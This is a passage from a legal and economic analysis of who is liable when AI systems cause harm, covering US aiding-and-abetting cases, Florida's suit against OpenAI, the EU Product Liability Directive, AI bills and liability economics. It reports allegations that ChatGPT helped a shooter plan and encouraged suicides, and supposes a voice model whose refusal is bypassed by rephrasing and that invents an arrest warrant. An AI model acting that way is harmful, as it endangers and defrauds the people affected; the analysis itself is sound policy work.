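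The Court did not clear Cisco of breaking the law or of aiding torture. Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting the abuses in question. Sotomayor also doubted the foreign policy concern, pointing out that the American government had condemned the persecution for years and that China had not objected to the lawsuit. Barrett answered that the Constitution gives such judgements to Congress and the president.

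Lawyers at Freshfields concluded that the decision had largely removed a significant risk for multinational companies, which had faced lawsuits that were expensive to defend and could last for years whatever their merits (Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues (2026), in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*). An AI company that customised a model to help a foreign police force find dissidents would benefit from the ruling too. Congress could change that, and the ruling does not cover claims under other laws.

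The part about torture victims is more relevant to the woman in hospital. Barrett relied on a 1994 decision that refused to read liability for aiding and abetting into a securities law that did not mention it. If a federal law on debt collection or telephone calls also does not mention aiding and abetting, the provider will cite both rulings. The woman's best aiding-and-abetting claim would therefore probably be under her state's ordinary tort law.

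### Custom software for one customer

In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), a federal appeals court in Chicago considered whether tailored support for a customer could make a supplier liable under a statute that does cover some helpers. G.G. ran away from home at 13, and a trafficker sold her through advertisements on Backpage, a website notorious for such ads. Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, had supplied Backpage for years. G.G. and her mother alleged that Salesforce had repeatedly advised Backpage on its needs and provided custom software and support that helped the website grow.

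Federal law lets trafficking victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking. The judges voted two to one to let the case proceed. They treated Backpage's business as the venture, so Salesforce did not have to know about G.G. or her trafficker. Public accusations against Backpage were already widespread, which helped show what Salesforce should have known. Salesforce's alleged support also went well beyond selling a standard program to a stranger.

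This was a pleading-stage ruling under a statute unusually generous to plaintiffs. For ordinary aiding and abetting, "should have known" is not enough, so a court could accept all the allegations against Salesforce and still dismiss a common-law claim. The case does show that a lawful, general product can become part of one customer's wrongdoing through the work the supplier does for that customer. The voice-model provider would be in a similar position if its staff read news reports about the collector's threats and then helped the collector raise the share of calls that ended in payment.

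Customising a product for an honest purpose should count for much less. A provider might add a regional accent or connect the model to the firm's telephone system without learning anything about threats. The aiding claim against Google over Character.AI raised the same problem.

WhatsApp's case against NSO Group rested on NSO's own conduct, so WhatsApp did not need to prove that NSO had aided a wrongdoer. NSO, an Israeli company, sold governments a spyware program called Pegasus, which in 2019 reached about 1,400 devices through WhatsApp's calling system. NSO argued that its customers operated the program and chose the targets. But NSO's engineers had studied WhatsApp's code, built a way to send malicious messages through WhatsApp's servers, and automated the process so that customers had to do little more than supply a telephone number.

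In December 2024 a federal judge in California held NSO itself liable under computer-hacking laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded about $168 million the next year, nearly all of it punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

NSO's customers may also have done wrong, but that was no defence because NSO had broken the law through its own acts. Producing a stern voice, unlike breaking into a phone, is not unlawful in itself. The voice-model provider's position would be closer to NSO's if it ran the collection campaign for its customer, who supplied only a list of debtors.

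### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). The lawsuit, which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concerns violence by people who used ChatGPT directly rather than through another business.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, focuses partly on a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. The accused student had allegedly asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, and when the student union was busiest. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to operate his Glock handgun. The complaint also describes the deaths of two graduate students at the University of South Florida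 in 2026. The suspect in that case had allegedly asked about disposing of bodies.

To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, Florida quotes the company's 2023 report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that unsafe requests could lead the model to give advice on committing crimes. Florida also alleges that OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-4o, for one week instead of the months it needed, to release it before a rival product from Google.

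The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" murder, but all ten counts concern OpenAI's own conduct, and none is a claim for aiding and abetting. Four allege violations of Florida's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices, which carries penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety.

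OpenAI denies responsibility for the university shooting and has said that ChatGPT only provided factual information. In separate federal lawsuits over the same attack, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of facts and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow of one of the victims replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

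Florida's case was in federal court for part of the summer, but in September a judge returned it to state court, ruling that a state claim does not become a federal one just because it relies partly on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). Later that month the state asked for an order stopping OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

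Florida had good reason not to plead aiding and abetting. ChatGPT is open to everyone, like Twitter, and a general warning in a technical report is similar to the gun manufacturers' knowledge that some dealers break the law. The complaint does not allege that anyone at OpenAI read the student's conversations before the shooting. OpenAI's computers stored his questions, but a company does not consciously take part in a murder just by storing a record of someone planning it.

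The comparison with Twitter is less favourable to OpenAI, though, on how much help each company gave. Twitter passed on what ISIS supporters had written, while ChatGPT composed an answer to each of the student's questions. Those answers may not have helped him much, since a Glock's manual also explains how to operate it, and a jury might reasonably conclude that the student would have found the information anyway. Florida's case looks stronger where the state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged someone or suggested a next step, as it does in describing several suicides.

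Negligence fits the facts better, and *Hamilton* is only a partial answer to it because OpenAI can see conversations, refuse requests and close accounts, while the manufacturers had no such control over a gun after selling it. The dispute would then be about what reasonable care requires. Nearly everyone who asks when a student union is busy has an innocent reason, and the question becomes alarming only alongside the questions about killing. OpenAI would have needed a system that connected them and a sensible rule for what to do next. The complaint cannot settle whether such a system was practical in April 2025 or how many harmless users it would have reported, because both questions depend on evidence.

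The gun's maker faces much less legal risk because the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act would bar most claims against it over the shooting, even though its product was used to kill the victims. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI developers, although some bills would give them a form of immunity.

### An ordinary account, special help and a known fraud

Suppose the debt collector had simply opened an account with the voice-model provider, paid by card and accepted the standard terms. Under *Taamneh* and Mexico's case, a claim for aiding and abetting would almost certainly fail, because the provider gave this firm the same service as everyone else and knew only that some customers would misuse it. A negligence claim would also be hard to win, unless the provider had ignored an easy and obvious precaution, such as training the model not to impersonate the police.

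If the provider's engineers worked on the collector's calls, liability should depend on what they learned and what they changed. Making the voice clearer on a bad telephone line is ordinary technical support. But adjusting it so that debtors would believe they were talking to an officer is close to what Cisco allegedly did for the Chinese police, and state tort law would let the woman sue over it.

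Continuing to serve the collector after learning of the fraud is harder to classify, because the provider may do nothing new. The provider would call this a failure to act and quote Thomas's remark that communications companies have no general duty to cut off wrongdoers. But Thomas was writing about platforms with huge numbers of users, where the wrongdoer's posts were a tiny part of the traffic. Here almost everything on the account is part of the fraud. The provider's servers also generate every call, and the provider charges for each one, so it arguably acts again each time.

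A court could accept that argument and still ask whether the provider wanted the fraud to succeed. Sotomayor's approach in *Cox* would let a jury infer this if the provider was nearly certain that the customer's next call would be fraudulent, while the reasoning in Mexico's case suggests more is needed. A negligence claim wouldn't require proof that the provider wanted the fraud to succeed. In *Hamilton*, New York's judges suggested a duty to stop supplying a distributor known to be feeding the illegal market, which is easy to extend to a customer known to be committing fraud.

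The quality of the notice also matters. One anonymous complaint might come from a competitor, or from a debtor who resents calls about a real debt, so it should oblige the provider to investigate rather than close the account at once. Once its staff have heard the threats of arrest on the recordings, there is little left to investigate. If they listened on Monday and the agent called the woman on Friday, she would have a much better case than someone the agent had called the week before.

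## How European law and American bills divide liability between developer and deployer

American judges have had to decide case by case how far a supplier's liability extends, while the European Union has answered part of the question by statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for certain harms from defective products even if they took every care. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers software. The United States has no equivalent for AI, only a California statute about one defence and bills with opposing aims.

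The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A directive works through national law, and if a government is late in passing that law, an injured person normally can't sue a private company on the directive itself. Many governments are late. Baird (2026) found in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other countries had draft laws. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's parliament passed its version in October, in time for the deadline.

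A product is "placed on the market" when it is first supplied in the EU, a definition that is hard to apply to hosted software. If a provider launched its voice model in November 2026 and a debt collector signs up in January 2027, the provider may argue that the 1985 rules still apply. That argument should weaken with each big update, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

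### Software and the harms that count

Software is a product under the Directive whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Information, however, is not a product under the Directive. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that printing bad advice about treating pain with grated horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product, and the Directive similarly excludes the content of e-books and media files. A voice-model provider could compare its agent's threats to the newspaper column, but the comparison looks weak because the model composes the threats itself.

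Under the Directive, a person can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for the loss of data they did not use professionally. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination by themselves. The Directive would therefore not have helped Derek Mobley against Workday, or the Illinois workers whose employers scanned their fingers without consent.

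The woman's chest pains and hospital stay could count as damage under the Directive, but the money she paid the debt collector could not. Suppose her damages total $100,000, with $95,000 for treatment, lost wages and suffering, and $5,000 for what the collector tricked her into paying. The Directive covers at most $95,000, and compensation for suffering depends on national law.

### When the maker of a component pays

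If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the injured person can claim from the manufacturers of both. A firm that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a debt collector that builds a calling agent is probably the agent's manufacturer, with the voice model as a component of the agent.

In the example of the honest collector, the agent invents an arrest warrant. If that makes the model defective, and therefore the agent too, the woman can claim her full loss from either company. Whichever company pays can then seek reimbursement from the other under national law. Neither a contract nor national law can limit what the companies owe her. If the provider is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative there.

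A special rule for small software makers allows a manufacturer that builds their software into its product to agree in advance not to seek recourse from them. The manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. A start-up that supplies a speech module to a large bank might ask for this clause, though the bank does not have to agree.

A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect is due to the finished product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. This defense resembles the American component-parts rule, and DuPont could probably have relied on it, since Vitek had designed the jaw implant.

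This defence may decide the case when the collector is dishonest. A calling agent built to threaten people with arrest arguably lacks the safety that the public can expect, so it could be a defective product. But the collector designed it that way, so even if the woman proved that the agent was defective, the provider would have a good defence unless she could also show a defect in the model.

### A dangerous use without a defect

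A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including some misuse. The Directive's preamble describes this as misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as that by a machine operator who stops concentrating or by a child. Another passage ties foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and fraud meets only the second of those conditions. A van that runs properly is not defective because a bank robber drives it, and the provider will argue that its voice model likewise worked properly for the debt collector.

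The woman's best reply is that, under the Directive, a third party's crime does not automatically protect the manufacturer. A product can be defective because hackers can break into it, and Article 13 provides that a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party's act also caused the harm. But a hacked product failed to keep an intruder out, whereas the voice model did what its own customer told it to do. She must still establish that the model was defective before she can use Article 13.

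Her argument is more promising if the provider's safeguard hardly worked. In the earlier example, the model refused to play a police officer until the collector asked for "a stern man with a badge". If a court found that this weak safeguard made the model less safe than the public could expect, the collector's trick would not reduce what the provider owed her. In an American negligence case, the provider could argue that the same trick was a superseding cause.

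A provider also cannot cure a defective model by warning customers not to impersonate the police. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so the woman must do more than show that a rival company sells a model that refuses such requests.

### Help with proof

Once the woman has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. She might ask for its tests of how readily the model impersonated officials, or for logs of the collector's calls. If the provider fails to do so, the court must presume that the model was defective. It must also presume a defect if the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

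Another presumption seems written with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the harm, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or why this makes her case hard to prove. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Some of this would help people like Samsung's users, who lost in Illinois because they could not show that the company had access to their face data. They would still need a plausible claim before they could see any documents.

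These rules help victims most when the agent malfunctions. If an honest collector's agent invents a warrant, the woman may not know why, but the provider can probably find out. If the collector wrote the threats into the agent's instructions, the cause is already known, and the dispute is about what safety the public can expect. A presumption about technical facts doesn't settle that.

The provider's control over a hosted model also limits its defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update or a missing update that was needed for safety. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states may restrict this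 defence.

### When a customer becomes the manufacturer

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer unless it proves that the harm came from a part it had not changed. Where no specific safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change counts as one if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the hazard's nature or increases the risk.

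This definition fits general-purpose models poorly. A provider that advertises a model for almost any conversation has presumably foreseen a wide range of purposes, so a customer can put the model to a new use without substantially modifying it. Control is also hard to judge. The Directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises a modification or can supply updates. A provider that sells fine-tuning on its own servers authorises the resulting modification, and may therefore remain liable for a model that the customer considers its own.

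Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of customising a model. Writing a prompt is at the low end, followed by changing settings and giving the model company documents to consult. Fine-tuning goes deeper, and distillation, in which a new, smaller model learns to imitate a large one, is at the far end. They suggest keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can test whether it produces the same harmful output. If it doesn't, the customer's changes are probably to blame.

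That test would help a court with the invented warrant but much less with the dishonest collector, since the unmodified model would presumably produce the same threats if given the same instructions. Hacker and Holweg think a provider generally should not be liable for risks that arise only from how a customer applies its model, except in a few situations, such as when the provider failed to warn about limitations it knew of.

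Reed and colleagues point out that commercial confidentiality is probably one reason companies don't pass such warnings on to customers. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulators enforce, is meant to get the warnings to them. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on them documentation of what the models can and cannot do. The duty has applied since August 2025, and a provider that breaches it can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Openly licensed models are exempt from this duty if the provider publishes their parameters and certain other information, except for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk.

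Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, with a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm does the last of these when it turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants. In all three cases, the original provider must cooperate and hand over necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore avoid this duty to help with safety by banning such changes in its terms of use.

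The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not debt collection, so the collector would not become a high-risk provider just by threatening people. The list also matters less for now, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in late 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the resulting package pared back the Act and delayed a core part of it.

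A different test applies to someone who modifies a general-purpose model itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifier generally becomes a provider if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, yet it can remove a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg would therefore also ask whether a modification creates or increases a risk. They want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to also become a new manufacturer under the Directive, so that firms would face one threshold instead of two.

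The AI Act does not itself entitle the woman to compensation. If the provider broke one of the Act's rules, she could use the breach to have the court presume a defect, but only if the rule was a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. A duty to send documents to the debt collector was probably not meant to protect her.

### Free software supplied outside commerce

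The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A researcher who posts a voice model on a public repository as a hobby is not liable under it, even if a company later builds the model into a product it sells. The company is liable for the model's defects and has nobody to claim reimbursement from under the Directive, which gives it a reason to test a free model carefully before using it.

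The Directive applies to software if the supplier takes payment, or if it takes personal data and uses them for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. It also covers products that a business supplies free of charge in the course of commercial activity, so a large company that posts its model's weights to attract customers to its paid services may fall outside the open-source exclusion. A non-profit organisation usually benefits from the exclusion, unless its supply is commercial. It is also debatable whether a model with published weights but secret training data and a restrictive licence counts as open-source software.

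### The fault rules Europe withdrew

The Directive leaves national negligence law in place, so the woman could also sue the provider for negligence, alleging that it ignored complaints about the collector. The provider's carelessness would matter in that claim, but the Directive's rules that help claimants prove their case would not apply.

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant to fill this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did or failed to do, though claimants would usually still have had to prove the fault. Because the proposal covered claims under national law, it could have helped with financial loss and discrimination where national law compensates for them. The Commission withdrew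 it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026, Members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether the EU needs a new liability law for AI. Stanciuc reports that Socialists and Greens want one, and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants it to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, replied that the Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets rules for companies and lets authorities fine them, and fines don't compensate people who are harmed. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing. Incidents during testing may involve no product on the market, so the Product Liability Directive might not cover them.

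### American proposals

American legislators disagree on whether developers should face more liability or less. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would create a federal right to sue developers and deployers. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, offered state legislatures a stricter text, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

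A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). The draft seems to have grown out of an outline by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

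Two other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use for their clients, and Illinois's SB 3444 covers disasters involving the most advanced models. California's AB 316 is narrower than any of these, but it is in force.

| Text | Duty and standard of fault | Misuse by a customer | Safe harbour | Status in December 2026 |
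|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care in design and warnings; strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Developer can be liable if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable; deployer is liable for intentional misuse | None; following safety rules is only evidence | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | State product liability law, with a list of safety practices that courts must consider | Weak safeguards against foreseeable misuse can help to prove a defect | None | Model text with no legal force of its own |
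| SAFE AI Act | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | A customer's deliberate fraud seems to fall outside it | None reported | Discussion draft |
| AB 316 | No new duty; a defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame others | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RISE Act | Developer must publish documentation of the model and its limits | Professional remains responsible for using the tool carefully | Immunity for errors, except for recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct | Introduced in the Senate, June 2025; not enacted |
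| SB 3444 | Developer must publish safety and transparency reports | Can protect a developer even if a criminal used its model | Immunity for very large harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Introduced in Illinois in 2026 |

The *AI LEAD Act* page on PolicyRisk, a legislation-tracking service, also lists the bill as only introduced. If Congress passes it, it will apply to every lawsuit filed from then on, even over earlier harm. Developers could object that they had no chance to adjust their prices or safeguards beforehand.

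The AI LEAD Act defines harm more broadly than the European Directive, including financial and reputational injury and severe emotional distress. It is also more favorable to victims of foreseeable misuse. A product can be defective if it is unreasonably dangerous when "misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the bill does not require the misuse to be lawful. In a claim over careless design, the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which could be a model that effectively refuses to impersonate the police.

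A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the AI system or intentionally misuses it. A use the developer intended is not misuse, and if the developer specified no intended use, the court infers one from how the developer marketed and distributed the product. If the provider's sales staff had offered the collector a police voice for frightening debtors, the collector would be using the model as its developer intended. A court might then have to dismiss the collector from the federal claim, as long as the provider was in the case and could pay. The woman could presumably still sue the collector for fraud under state law.

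The dismissal rule makes better sense for an honest deployer. A clinic that used a defective model as intended could leave the lawsuit once the developer was a party to it. But if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the clinic would pay in its place and could try to recover the money later. That gives the clinic a reason to avoid suppliers that could not pay for the harm they cause. The bill has no matching rule that makes the developer pay for a missing deployer.

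The Future of Life Institute's bill puts more of the burden on the model provider. The developer of a frontier model counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Prompting, routine fine-tuning, and any change the developer should have known its release would enable do not count as substantial alterations. The last category would include the removal of safeguards from many open-weight models. Neither this bill nor the AI LEAD Act has an exclusion like Europe's for free software.

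The list of safety practices in the Institute's bill is unusually specific about misuse. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether its refusals were reasonably hard to get around, whether the developer monitored use, and whether it investigated reports of harm promptly, along with tests from before the model's release. The developer has to keep the relevant records for at least six years, and if it cannot produce them, the court may assume they would have counted against it. This brings much of negligence law into the definition of a defect, since a model could be defective partly because the developer ignored complaints.

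AB 316 does much less. It stops California defendants from avoiding liability just by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the plaintiff still has to win under existing law. This would hardly affect the provider in the debt-collector case, whose better argument is that a human planned the fraud.

The two immunity bills differ in whom they leave without compensation. The RISE Act at least assumes that a doctor or lawyer stands between the model and the patient or client, has professional duties and probably carries insurance. It would not help the voice-model provider, because a debt collector is not a learned professional. SB 3444 applies only when at least 100 people die or suffer serious injury, or when property damage reaches $1 billion. One woman in hospital could sue the provider under ordinary law, but the victims of a catastrophe might not be able to, even if the same carelessness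 had caused their injuries and hers. The likely wrongdoer in a catastrophe could never pay for all the harm, so this immunity would apply where the victims most needed a second defendant. Its supporters could answer that no company can insure against harm on that scale.

### Who pays for the debt collector's call

Suppose the collector has an ordinary account, writes the threats itself and breaks the provider's terms. The provider never trained the model to refuse to impersonate the police, and ignored complaints about the calls for a month. The woman's loss is $100,000, including the $5,000 she paid, and a court assigns 80 percent of the responsibility to the collector.

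Under the European Directive, the collector may owe the woman up to $95,000 as the maker of a defective calling agent, and it owes her the rest under national fraud law. The provider probably owes her nothing under the Directive, because its model did what the customer asked and, if the agent was defective, the provider can blame the collector's design. The ignored complaints matter mainly to a separate negligence claim. If a court found the model itself defective, however, she could collect the whole $95,000 from the provider, which would then have to seek the collector's share from the collector.

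Under the AI LEAD Act, the collector is liable because it intentionally misused the model. The provider is probably liable too if the woman proves that a refusal would have been a reasonable alternative design and that the model was not reasonably safe without one. The complaints would help show that impersonation was foreseeable, if the provider received them before it supplied the version that called her. The full $100,000 is then recoverable, because financial injury counts. But the bill makes each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which combines two different rules. If a judge reads the last part literally, the provider owes only $20,000, even if the collector has gone bankrupt. If a judge gives "jointly and severally" its usual meaning, the provider owes the full $100,000.

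The Future of Life Institute's bill is the worst of the three for this provider. The voice model would first have to qualify as a frontier model, which is plausible if it can both talk and reason and could cause severe psychological harm without human control. Writing the prompts would not make the collector the manufacturer. The bill requires a court to consider both the missing refusal and the unread complaints, so a finding of defect is likely. The woman could then recover at least the $95,000 from either company, but her claim for the other $5,000 would depend on how her state's product liability law treats financial loss.

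The provider could seek the collector's 80 percent share, or $76,000 of the $95,000. If its terms also required the collector to cover the remaining $19,000 and its legal fees, the bill would void that clause.

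## Whether upstream liability buys safety or drives suppliers away

A provider that has to pay for its customers' fraud may make its model harder to misuse. It may also raise its prices, refuse customers in whole industries such as debt collection, or stop selling the model. The outcome depends mainly on what safeguards cost, how much of the harm customers could afford to compensate, and how much of the model's value the provider receives as income.

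### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a law professor and one of the first writers on the economics of accidents, proposed that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. A court does not have to tell this party, the cheapest cost avoider, which precautions to take, because the party will pay for any precaution that costs less than the liability it prevents.

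An invented example shows how this might work for AI. Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same voice model and together cause $50 million a year in expected harm (the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability), or $50,000 each. The provider can run a filter for $10 million a year that cuts the total by 60 percent, to $20 million. Or each deployer can spend $20,000 a year checking its own scripts and calls, which cuts its expected harm by the same 60 percent. Doing both reduces harm no further than doing either one.

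Either measure prevents $30 million of harm, which is more than it costs. But the checks cost $20 million in total because a thousand firms each have to do what the provider can do once, so the provider is the cheapest cost avoider.

For deliberate wrongs, the principle seems to imply the opposite. The debt collector can avoid its fraud at no cost by not committing it, so it should bear the whole cost. That would be enough if courts could make the collector pay.

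### Deployers who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Such people take too little care. They also take up too many risky activities, because other people bear part of the cost.

Suppose the 1,000 deployers can pay for only 20 percent of the harm they cause. Each then expects to pay $10,000 a year in damages instead of $50,000. The checks would reduce that to $4,000, but no firm will spend $20,000 on them to save $6,000. The deployers also won't pay the provider to build the filter, because it would cost each of them $10,000 and save each only $6,000.

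Shavell found that this problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful firm avoids liability altogether under negligence but only lowers its chance of having to pay under strict liability. In the example, a strictly liable deployer would do the checks only if it could pay for at least two thirds of the harm, while 40 percent would be enough under negligence. A deployer that could pay for only 20 percent would skip the checks under either rule.

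Shavell's ranking depends on treating care as effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money. This is probably because a firm facing bankruptcy would lose its money anyway, so it gives up less by spending some on safety first. Most of the safety work AI companies do costs money, so the advantage of a negligence rule is less certain than Shavell's model suggests.

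Dividing liability by blame doesn't solve the problem either. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would trace the deliberate choices of the developer, deployer and user, and give each a share of liability based on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. The debt collector would owe the largest share, but that is the share the woman is least likely to recover.

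One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to somebody else who has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A provider of hosted access often fits that description.

### Making the manufacturer pay the rest

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) worked out when it makes sense to hold manufacturers liable. Their model assumes that many manufacturers compete to sell a product that can injure third parties, buyers can see how safe the product is, manufacturers can always pay damages, and victims receive compensation automatically, without legal costs.

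Hay and Spier find that only buyers should be liable if they can pay for all the harm they do. Buyers will then take care, and they will pay extra for a safer product because it reduces the damages they owe. If buyers cannot pay in full, the best form of strict liability in the basic model is residual liability, in which the buyer pays what it can and the manufacturer covers the rest.

A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be what the manufacturer spends on safety for each unit, *y* the cost of the buyer's own precautions, *p* the probability of an injury, *d* the damage, and *w* the part of the damage that the buyer pays. The manufacturer pays the rest, *d* − *w*. Raising *x* or *y* lowers *p*. Competition brings the price down to the manufacturer's expected cost, *x* + *p*(*d* − *w*). The buyer also expects to pay *pw* in damages and *y* for precautions. The buyer's total expected cost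 is therefore *x* + *y* + *pd*, which is also the cost to society.

Buyers therefore buy the right amount, and manufacturers build in the right amount of safety. But buyers take too little care, because an accident can cost them no more than *w*. Making them pay first gives them some reason to be careful, which they would lose if the manufacturer paid for everything.

In the example, residual liability makes the provider responsible for the unpaid 80 percent, or $40 million a year. The filter reduces that to $16 million. The provider spends $10 million to save $24 million, so it gains $14 million by filtering.

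Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers cannot control how customers use a product after the sale. A provider that can close customers' accounts has more ways to reduce harm than those manufacturers, which strengthens the case for making the provider liable. But Hay and Spier also ask where the chain of liable companies should end. The man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck, and they leave open whether all three suppliers should have paid. A fraudulent call may similarly involve a model provider, a cloud company and a telephone network. Under Calabresi's principle, the company that could stop the fraud at the lowest cost would be liable.

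### Harmless customers may leave first

Residual liability works less well when some customers are much more dangerous than others. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of buyers do no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1 percent each do $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer isn't liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys.

If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, the average sale costs it another $3 and the price rises to $13. That is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave. Only the dangerous buyers remain, so the price rises to $310, and they still buy. For every hundred potential buyers, the value the product creates after subtracting the harm falls from about $296 to one cent.

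Hay and Spier chose the numbers to make the result extreme. More generally, the result depends on which customers leave first when the price goes up. If the dangerous ones do, residual liability works better than holding only customers liable. A fraudster who can frighten someone out of $5,000 in one call will probably tolerate a higher price than a dentist who uses the same model to confirm appointments, so a surcharge on every call could drive away legitimate customers first.

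The manufacturers in this model cannot tell the two groups apart, but a provider that asks customers about their business and monitors how they use the technology can charge the debt collector more than the dentist, or refuse to serve the debt collector.

Providers also have trouble telling which customers could pay damages. A bank will pay for its own mistakes, so the provider can offer it a low price, while a shell company's victims will sue the provider. The shell company will therefore pretend to be as solvent as the bank. In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers separate the two by offering an excessively safe version that appeals only to customers who worry about damages. The bank might then get an AI model that refuses too many requests. Residual liability is still the better rule if enough customers are insolvent.

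### When the provider withdraws

So far we have assumed that the provider stays in business. Now suppose the model is worth $100 million a year to society, before subtracting harm and the cost of safeguards, but the provider earns only $15 million of that and cannot raise its prices.

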